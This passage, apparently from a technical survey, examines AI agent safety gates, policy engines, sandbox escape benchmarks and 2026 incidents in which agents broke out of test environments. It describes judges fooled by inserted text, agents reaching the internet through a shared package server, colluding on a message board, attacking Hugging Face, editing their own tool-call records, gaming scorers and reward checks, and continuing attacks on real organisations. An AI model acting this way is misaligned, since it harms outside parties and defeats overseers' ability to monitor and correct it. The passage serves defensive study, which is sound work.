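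More varied training can help a classifier handle a new agent model, but it may not help with a new kind of task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict whether an agent's run would succeed, which differs from spotting violations but raises the same problem. Adding a second agent model's runs to the training data raised the predictor's AUC on a third, unseen agent model from about 0.80 to 0.84. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many other benchmarks it had trained on. If judges behave similarly, replacing the model inside Ray's assistant might do little harm, while giving the assistant a new kind of work would require a new set of labelled violations.

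### When someone sets out to mislead the judge

An attacker doesn't have to wait for conditions to change. Planted text can alter what the judge receives while leaving the action just as harmful. Ray measures this with a margin *η*, the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause by changing the judge's input within some limit, such as a number of inserted words. A gate calibrated to a risk of *δ* on ordinary violations then guarantees only

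risk ≤ *δ* + *Hη*.

If the attacker can raise the miss rate by one percentage point, the guarantee for a 20-step run goes from 5% to 25%.

Ray tested one 16-token insertion on 11 judges at a fixed threshold. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. Ray wrote the insertion in advance and used it unchanged, so an attacker who tailored the text to each judge might well raise the miss rate further.

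An operator who can verify that the margin *η* is below *δ*/*H* at every threshold can restore the certificate by calibrating to the stricter target *δ*/*H* − *η*. With 0.25% allowed per step and a margin of 0.15%, the target becomes 0.10%, which requires 999 labelled violations and causes more false blocks. Verifying the margin is hard because testing attacks gives only a lower bound on *η*, and the increases Ray found were at least 80 times the 0.25% available. If the attacker can give violations the same scores as permitted actions, a score-based rule can catch every violation only by blocking everything.

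Designers can instead reduce what an attacker can change, as Anthropic does by keeping tool results away from its judge. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that would cross its sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a substitute for the user's approval. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and is most likely to err in hostile or unusual situations.

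Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products against hidden instructions, with 720 attempts on each model. Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. With Anthropic's judge in place, no attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. But only 0.09% had succeeded without Claude Code's safeguards, so that result is much stronger evidence about the models than about the judge.

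### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The analysis so far has treated the agent's proposals as fixed, but a live agent reacts to a refusal. Ray proves that this can make recordings of runs without a gate useless for predicting how much checking and blocking a gate will have to do. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a refusal, one gives up and can be left alone, while the other may try a new violation, so a gate that must prevent all violations has to keep checking and blocking it. The operator can't determine which agent it has from runs without a gate, no matter how many it records.

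Ray therefore ran the full AgentDojo tasks with a small agent and a judge that could block each tool call. Each setting covered 949 episodes.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, low threshold | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The first judge stopped nearly all the attacks because it blocked nearly everything. In the office-work setting, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The second judge interfered little with the agents' work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma-2-9B, a middling performer on the 132 instructions, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds that Ray tried in two of the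 settings.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them pair by pair. With the first judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the second judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the refusals, which led the agent to act differently and encounter an attack it would otherwise have missed. Some may be due to variation between runs, since 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first run and 38 in the second. Even so, an operator who counted only blocked attacks would overestimate how well both gates work.

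A gate can stop fewer permitted actions if it takes its own earlier refusals into account. In a two-step example where Ray could calculate every possible rule, the best rule that took earlier refusals into account stopped an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run at a 5% risk. Rules that used only the current score and step stopped 0.86, and a single fixed threshold stopped 1.14. These figures assume the operator knows exactly how the agent responds to being blocked, which is rarely true for real agents.

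In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to learn the agent's behaviour from recorded runs. Their monitor describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each situation follows another and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor stops or warns the agent, possibly well before the agent breaks any rule.

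In simulated household tasks without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent at any estimate below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. Warning the agent at the same threshold instead resulted in 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% completed tasks, which looks like a better trade-off where some unsafe runs are tolerable. In driving simulations, false alarms on safe drives rose sharply with the threshold, from none at 30% to 75% of cases at 50% and every case at 70%.

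Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but a formal guarantee for the household agent would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Such a guarantee would cover errors in the estimated probabilities but not a poor choice of facts to track. They recorded the runs before switching the monitor on and did not update the estimates afterwards, so the estimates don't reflect how the agent behaves after a warning.

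## Can an agent keep every rule and still defeat its purpose?

A policy is a proxy for what its author wants, and the daily cap that counted each of a supplier's accounts separately was a poor proxy. When a policy blocks a trace its author would accept, the refusal is needless. When it allows a trace its author would reject, the agent can do harm without breaking a rule, so no alarm is raised. Ray's guarantee that no sequence of proposals can get past a gate ensures only that traces stay within the policy, not that the policy's author would accept them.

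Researchers first studied specification gaming in trained systems, where training reinforces any trick that scores well on the objective. Permissions work differently, because nobody rewards an agent for satisfying them. For an agent trying to finish a task, the policy is an obstacle. If it closes the obvious route, a persistent agent will try others, and the ones still open are those the policy's author didn't think to close. This can happen within a single run and requires no intent to deceive.

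### Forbidden results from permitted steps

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models a simulated bank ledger. The stated rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get around the limit. None of the requests contained a hostile instruction, but most put some pressure on the model, for instance by describing an emergency. The 1,500 runs tested each model with no tools, with a transfer tool that recorded violations but allowed them, and with one that blocked them. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or made a prohibited transfer.

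| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral did in 2–18% of runs for three types of request. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports perfect compliance for both models.

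In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused, citing the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000 each. Yu and colleagues report several such splits but don't say how common they were. Many of the violations may have been single transfers over the limit, which any gate would stop.

The model broke a rule, since its instructions forbade splitting the transfer. But a gate that checks only the size of each transfer would allow both halves, so the written prohibition would depend entirely on the model's cooperation. The violation rates are weak evidence about current agents, because both models are far behind those in use in late 2026.

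The study also found that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%. The 41% comes from the setting in which the tool let violations through, so enforcement can't explain the difference, though Yu and colleagues say it does.

An agent may reach a forbidden result by combining different kinds of steps. In an example from *No Attack Required* (2026), an agent gives an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes the document. Each step is safe on its own, but together they let the collaborator change a public page.

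### Permitted tools and unforeseen ends

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that fails to load. Most of the agents had full access to files and commands, and nobody was attacking them. Agents showed unsafe behaviour of at least medium severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), and they left about half of these behaviours out of their reports to the user. Only one of 406 successful runs without errors included behaviour of that severity.

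One agent was asked to analyse a dataset from a website that kept refusing its requests. It found the site owner's contact details and sent an unsolicited email asking for the file. Another agent lacked permission to open a protected file, so it obtained the secret in that file from elsewhere on the machine, exposing unrelated secrets in the process. Because it never opened the file, it would not have violated a rule about who may open it. Jha and colleagues call this specification gaming.

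The 65% figure depends on a language model's labels, although these matched expert labels for 96.5% of the behaviours checked. It also comes from scenarios designed to obstruct the agent, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour were more common in newer and larger models. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense, since a more capable agent can find more of the options that a policy still allows.

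Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026) say OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents' environment to prevent such posts.

### Actions that are harmful only in context

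An agent can use a booking tool for its intended purpose and still book an appointment the patient hasn't approved. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, agents booked care without the patient's permission and sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. Agents read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs, but often broke them even then. In seven hard scenarios, 52 runs achieved every required outcome, but none passed the strict test, which also covers permissions.

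These failures look more like oversights than gaming. Among runs that achieved every outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts. The cause makes no difference to a gate, because the call to book an appointment is the same with or without consent. The gate needs a record of consent that it can check. If the patient agreed in conversation, someone or something has to interpret what they said.

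### Sapien: rules that remember earlier actions

Many of these problems arise because each rule applies to one call at a time. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine from Google whose rules cover whole sequences of calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain allow list has to permit both the tool that lists transactions and the tool that sends money, so the agent could pay any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's transactions.

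In Sapien, as in Progent, a language model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside text. The policy is an extended regular expression, a notation for patterns in sequences. It can require steps in a certain order, allow alternatives or repetition, or let two jobs interleave. Sapien converts the expression into an automaton like Schneider's, except that it also stores the results of earlier calls. A call may run only if adding it to the history produces the beginning of a permitted sequence.

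The history can be ambiguous. If the agent has two jobs that each start with an inbox search, Sapien may be unable to determine which search belongs to which job. It then keeps both interpretations until a later call fits only one.

Some requests can't be turned into a full policy at the start. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed on a web page, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and has the language model fill it once the agent has fetched the page. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can put a narrow yes-or-no question to a judge. An attacker who fools the judge gets past only that condition, and the others, such as a fixed recipient for the email, still apply.

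Tiffany and colleagues measured security by whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, rather than by how often a particular agent fell for an attack. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every judge, and that any gap filled from text under the attacker's control would permit everything.

| Test | Attacks blocked by an allow list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
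|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of 4 models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on each of 4 models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks across 32 applications. Tiffany and colleagues wrote its attacks to exploit tools that the user's task needs anyway, which is why the allow list does so badly there. An attack can't succeed if the policy blocks a tool it needs. Where the policy permitted every tool an attack needed, the researchers looked for a working sequence by replaying known attacks and having an AI model search for new ones, then settled the remaining cases by hand. A better search might find more gaps, so the percentages are not proofs.

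This kind of analysis is also useful for agents that nobody has hijacked, because it covers every sequence of actions the policy allows, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. If no permitted sequence pays a stranger, a well-meaning agent that misreads an invoice can't pay one either. The percentages don't apply as readily to such agents, because they are based on attackers' goals, and a misguided agent may cause harm that no attacker would pursue.

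### What Sapien could not stop

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo attacks that remained possible. Only 1.8% were due to rules that were looser than necessary, such as one that specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but didn't restrict the new recipient. Another 16.1% relied on reading, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted because it can't predict which pages a task will need.

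The other 82.1% depended on meaning. In most of these, the harm was in text the agent wrote, and no exact test could distinguish harmful text from acceptable text. In the rest, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker controlled. One goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of all successful attacks. It involved no tool call, so Sapien had nothing to block. The share that depended on meaning might also be smaller in practice, since real judges would catch some of the attacks.

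On Toolathlon, 84% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of content and 16% on loose rules. One of the attackers' goals was to change a rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. Because the agent is supposed to read the interviews and write that summary to that file, the attack can satisfy every rule about tools, order and destination even though the wrong person may get the job.

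*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports much the same result for a different monitor. The monitor blocked calls outside the agent's authorised scope and the forged messages used in the tests. It did not resolve the problem of "semantic authorisation", which is whether a request that arrives through a genuine channel authorises the action.

### What agents do after a refusal

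Agents often start gaming a rule after a refusal, so how they respond to refusals matters. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on tasks with rules about which tools to call, in what order and how often. In one setting, a call that broke a rule was blocked with a warning, but the agent could override the block by immediately repeating the identical call. In a stricter setting, repeats stayed blocked and the run ended after three violations of the same rule. The table shows averages over the seven models. A compliance score of 1 means a run satisfied every rule.

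| Response to a violation | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 65% |
| Warning | 0.85 | 67% |
| Firm block | 0.75 | 52% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Five models also gave fewer correct answers, and the average share of correct answers rose only because the other two improved a lot. Firm blocks reduced correct answers for all seven, partly because a model can't correct its mistakes once its run has been ended early. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway through a real transaction can also do harm.

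After a warning, the agents repeated the blocked call in 3,224 of 135,223 cases, or about 2.4%. The count includes only exact repeats, so an agent that changed one detail, or reached the same result through another tool, counted as having heeded the warning. The agents also had little reason to look for a way around the rules, because the tools did simple arithmetic. The study is good evidence that warnings help agents that make honest mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a refusal leads agents to game the rules.

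### What the usual remedies catch

A cumulative limit catches the split transfer if the operator keeps a running total per recipient rather than per account. The second $1,000 then exceeds the cap, whatever the agent intended. A total can't catch the document example, because sharing and publishing are different actions and neither exceeds a numerical limit. That takes a rule about the order of actions, which Sapien can express, but someone has to think to write it.

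Rules about effects, such as those of Wei and Xiong, cover any tool that declares the same effect, so an edit to a public wiki and a post on a message board would both count as publishing. Such rules can't check whether what the agent publishes is true.

Data tracking catches a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted email, and it can stop a labelled secret from leaving by an unexpected route. Tiffany and colleagues point out that such systems approve any action free of untrusted influence, so they don't protect against an agent that goes wrong by itself. For example, the agent that emailed the website's owner was responding to an error, not to a planted instruction.

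Narrower tasks leave an agent fewer ways to follow the rules while defeating their purpose. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts a session declares its purpose in advance, along with the resources and actions it may involve. The declaration can remove permissions the agent already has but cannot add any. This works well for "pay invoice 1042" but badly for "handle my inbox", because the policy's author can exclude almost nothing from such a broad task. The tools have to be narrow too. A rule can easily limit the amount field in a payment tool, but a tool that runs any program the agent writes has no such field to check. Narrow rules also block legitimate steps that nobody predicted. *ToolFence* (2026) sends those steps to a judge, so the judge's errors become a problem again.

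Human approval suits actions that are rare, easy to notice and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database. Tiffany and colleagues leave approval to a separate mechanism, because the user's request doesn't show how much risk the user will accept. The approver has to know about the whole sequence of actions, since two ordinary payments of $1,000 look harmless one at a time. Someone also has to be there to approve, and *No Attack Required* describes a rule requiring "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode", which an agent running by itself may treat as already satisfied. Even when the user is there, they may be the wrong person to ask. The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, whose permissions shouldn't depend on what any one customer wants.

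### Which cases can no rule state in advance?

Some harmful runs break no rule only because nobody anticipated them. An operator who knows that agents may leave messages on a wiki can easily write a rule against it. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a password leak that the enforcement mechanism misses because the specification doesn't mention it. The paper suggests limiting an agent to certain classes of capability, which would rule out the leak even though nobody listed it. This is default denial again, and it can block unanticipated harms of this kind as long as the agent doesn't need the capability for its work.

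Other cases are hard to capture in an exact rule even in hindsight. An operator who knows that an agent might turn a rejection into a recommendation can write "the summary must be faithful to the interviews", but a gate can't enforce that without a judge. A gate would also need a judge to decide whether a patient really agreed to an appointment, or which of two people called Bob the user meant. In Bob's case, the system may not contain the answer at all, so neither a better rule language nor a better judge would help. The agent, or the program that writes its policy, has to ask the user.

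## How well have sandboxes held against capable agents?

If Ray's assistant tidies files in a sandbox with no network connection, its programs can't contact the bank or post on a wiki, even if no policy mentions either. The operator only has to be right about what the code can reach. In 2026, several operators misjudged what the code could reach or what their agents would do, and the agents acted against real companies and people.

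### What a sandbox separates and what it shares

Every sandbox shares something with the machine or network around it, and any escape has to go through the shared part. A container gives programs their own files, process list and network settings, but the host's kernel still carries out their system calls. A flaw in that kernel can therefore expose the whole machine. So can a flaw in the software that manages the containers, or a setting that gives a container more privileges than it needs.

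An agent that takes over the kernel of a virtual machine controls only the simulated computer. To go further, it has to get past the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. Lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, simulate as little hardware as possible, so they start quickly and expose less code to attackers. They still share the hypervisor and the physical processor with other microVMs on the same machine.

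Network restrictions block outbound traffic or limit it to certain addresses, because code that can't touch the host machine can still do damage through an open internet connection, as any remote attacker can. Any services still reachable are shared with other users, and the agent may be able to use them to reach beyond the allowed addresses.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or a similar barrier, while many open-source agents and developers' own tools rely on ordinary containers for speed and compatibility. They cite a survey that lists over 200 weaknesses in containers and the software around them. They also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded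 privileges.

### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of a container. Most of the researchers who built it work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. To test this safely, they put each container inside a virtual machine and hid a short secret in the virtual machine's files. An agent succeeds if it retrieves the secret, but it is still inside the virtual machine.

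Each of the 18 tasks contains a weakness the researchers deliberately added, based on a documented type of flaw with a known attack. Four tasks involve software that coordinates groups of containers, eight involve the settings and software of a single container, and six involve the kernel. A specialist rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. The agent could run commands and was told to escape, but not which weakness to look for. Nobody monitored it or tried to stop it.

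The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, where the weaknesses resemble common mistakes in developers' tools. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The success rate rose steadily with the amount of text a model could process, so a container that holds for a short run may not hold for a long one.

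Within two months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its budget was 40 times larger than the earlier models', so some of the improvement may come from the longer runs. In all 14 runs that Mythos Preview failed, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent's own attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash in real use would end the agent's access and attract attention.

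The benchmark measures how well an agent can exploit a weakness that already exists in a container. Every task's intended escape route depends on a planted weakness, so the results don't show how often a carefully configured, fully patched container has an exploitable weakness. They also don't show how well virtual machines hold, because attacks on the hypervisor were outside the benchmark's scope. An operator can conclude that a capable agent will probably find any well-known mistake in a container's setup.

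Such mistakes are easy to make. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the secret by four routes nobody had planned, two of them through default settings in the surrounding virtual machine. A developer who sets up a container in an afternoon will presumably leave more such routes open than researchers who were thinking hard about escapes.

### A hardened network with no planted weakness

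An agent that leaves its sandbox still faces the defences of the network it reaches. AISI tests agents against such defences on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

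GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two Astra models worked without human help and found routes that the designers had not built in.

The conditions favoured the models because AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC still took the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience now.

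Irregular, a security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra, reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings can both be true if Irregular used a stricter definition of "hardened". Neither evaluation tested a sandbox directly, but they do suggest that an ordinary company network is a poor second line of defence if an agent escapes its sandbox.

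A model that fails on AISI's range can still cause harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had already taken part in an attack on a real company that July.

### OpenAI: a way out through a shared service

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real outside systems. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the isolation. At Anthropic, an environment that should have been sealed had an open internet connection. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

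OpenAI ran each test in its own container and controlled the network separately. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared internal package server that could fetch it from the internet. The server therefore had to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, and it failed to do either.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
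|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs can't get files they need. One tries and fails to reach the internet through the server, and others start leaving notes for one another there. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team observes some of the activity. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server. A monitor raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop. |
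| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings the server down. OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the server and closes the known routes. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board. |
| 9 July | Two agents take control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Network controls block one of them until it gets out through the server. |
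| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to the connection, and it discloses the incident. |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers that serve datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a connected group of machines. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller share. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

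The events of 9 July show how the layers depended on one another. The network controls held even after an agent had taken over the virtual machine, but they had to let traffic through to the package server, which had a flaw nobody knew about. In Anderson's terms, the server was part of the trusted computing base, although it was a large commercial product that nobody could have analysed completely.

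The message board worked like the temporary file in Lampson's confinement problem. At first the agents needed only the ordinary access they used to install software, not a flaw. The new board on the rebuilt server worked similarly. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the fix held for less than two days.

### Why the agents went looking

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to reason were also more likely to end up on the board.

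Training had rewarded this kind of searching. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by observing how it responded to inputs. The agent instead got into the program's storage location and copied it, which earned a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface with no such function. It took control of its machine to change the time, and this also earned a reward. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the research model's training runs. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply, though the overall rate stayed about the same.

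A leak in a training sandbox can do lasting damage. The research agents that set up the new message board in July had trained while the old server was leaking. OpenAI could rebuild the server in a day, but by then the model had probably learned that looking for gaps works.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that incident leaders did not realise the significance of the message board when they repaired the server. The monitor had raised an alert two weeks before the attack, so the weak point in this case was how people responded to it.

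### A second view of the OpenAI case

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

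They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already well established on the board took part. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

Wijk and colleagues also give a different account of the motive from OpenAI, which describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. In their account, within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that count as answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get around this check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If this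 account is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

Collaboration made the agents more capable. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Tests that put one agent in one sandbox, such as SandboxEscapeBench, may therefore underestimate what many agents can do when they share a service.

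The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this, but could not rule out having missed better-hidden examples. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it handed over, unless those logs and the transcripts are different records. Either way, operators should collect evidence about an agent's actions from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it.

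### Anthropic: a sealed environment that was open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the environments, meant that they did, so they got out without breaking any isolation.

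| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
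| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The rate of six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure how often Claude misuses an open connection, because many of the environments were presumably sealed as intended and gave Claude no connection to misuse.

The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and at least two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions either.

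In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September it had partly changed its mind, after its researchers re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

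Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Testing a connection to an outside address before each run would probably have exposed the mistake. Stating in the prompt that there was no internet access was no substitute for this test, and may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as fake.

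### AISI: open access by design

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own misconfiguration with AISI's case, in which internet access was deliberate. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It tested seven models in 122 runs across two cyber ranges. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems.

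In 10 of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single line of activity by one agent. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

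No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to in any of the 122 runs. The virtual machines protected AISI's systems, as intended, but left everyone else on the internet exposed. Checking only whether the sandbox held would have missed that exposure.

Separate sandboxes also failed to keep agents apart at AISI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The separation failed in both cases because all the agents could write to the same place, an internal server at OpenAI and a public website at AISI.

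AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI notes that nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside systems. It also admits that it had once judged open access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

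Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have flagged or blocked the actions as they happened.

### What the operators changed

No single fix covers all three cases. A stronger virtual machine might have helped at OpenAI but would have made no difference at Anthropic or AISI, where the agents used a connection that was already open.

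Limiting the connection isn't simple either. AISI opened the internet so that its agents could download tools. OpenAI provided a package server instead, but that server became the route out of the sandbox. An operator who wants agents to install software has to choose between these risks. The alternative is to preinstall a fixed set of software, which will sometimes lack something the agent needs.

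OpenAI removed the package server from the affected environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the group of machines. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, apart from a cached service for specific jobs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach, and using its own models to look for weaknesses. These changes address what went wrong in July, but they don't remove the dependence on shared parts, such as the hypervisor. Some designers respond by placing the controls further from the agent. Airlock, for example, is designed for cases where an agent has already taken over its virtual machine, as two of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July.

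OpenAI also added monitors that examine a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued despite an alert. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors complete runs and has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

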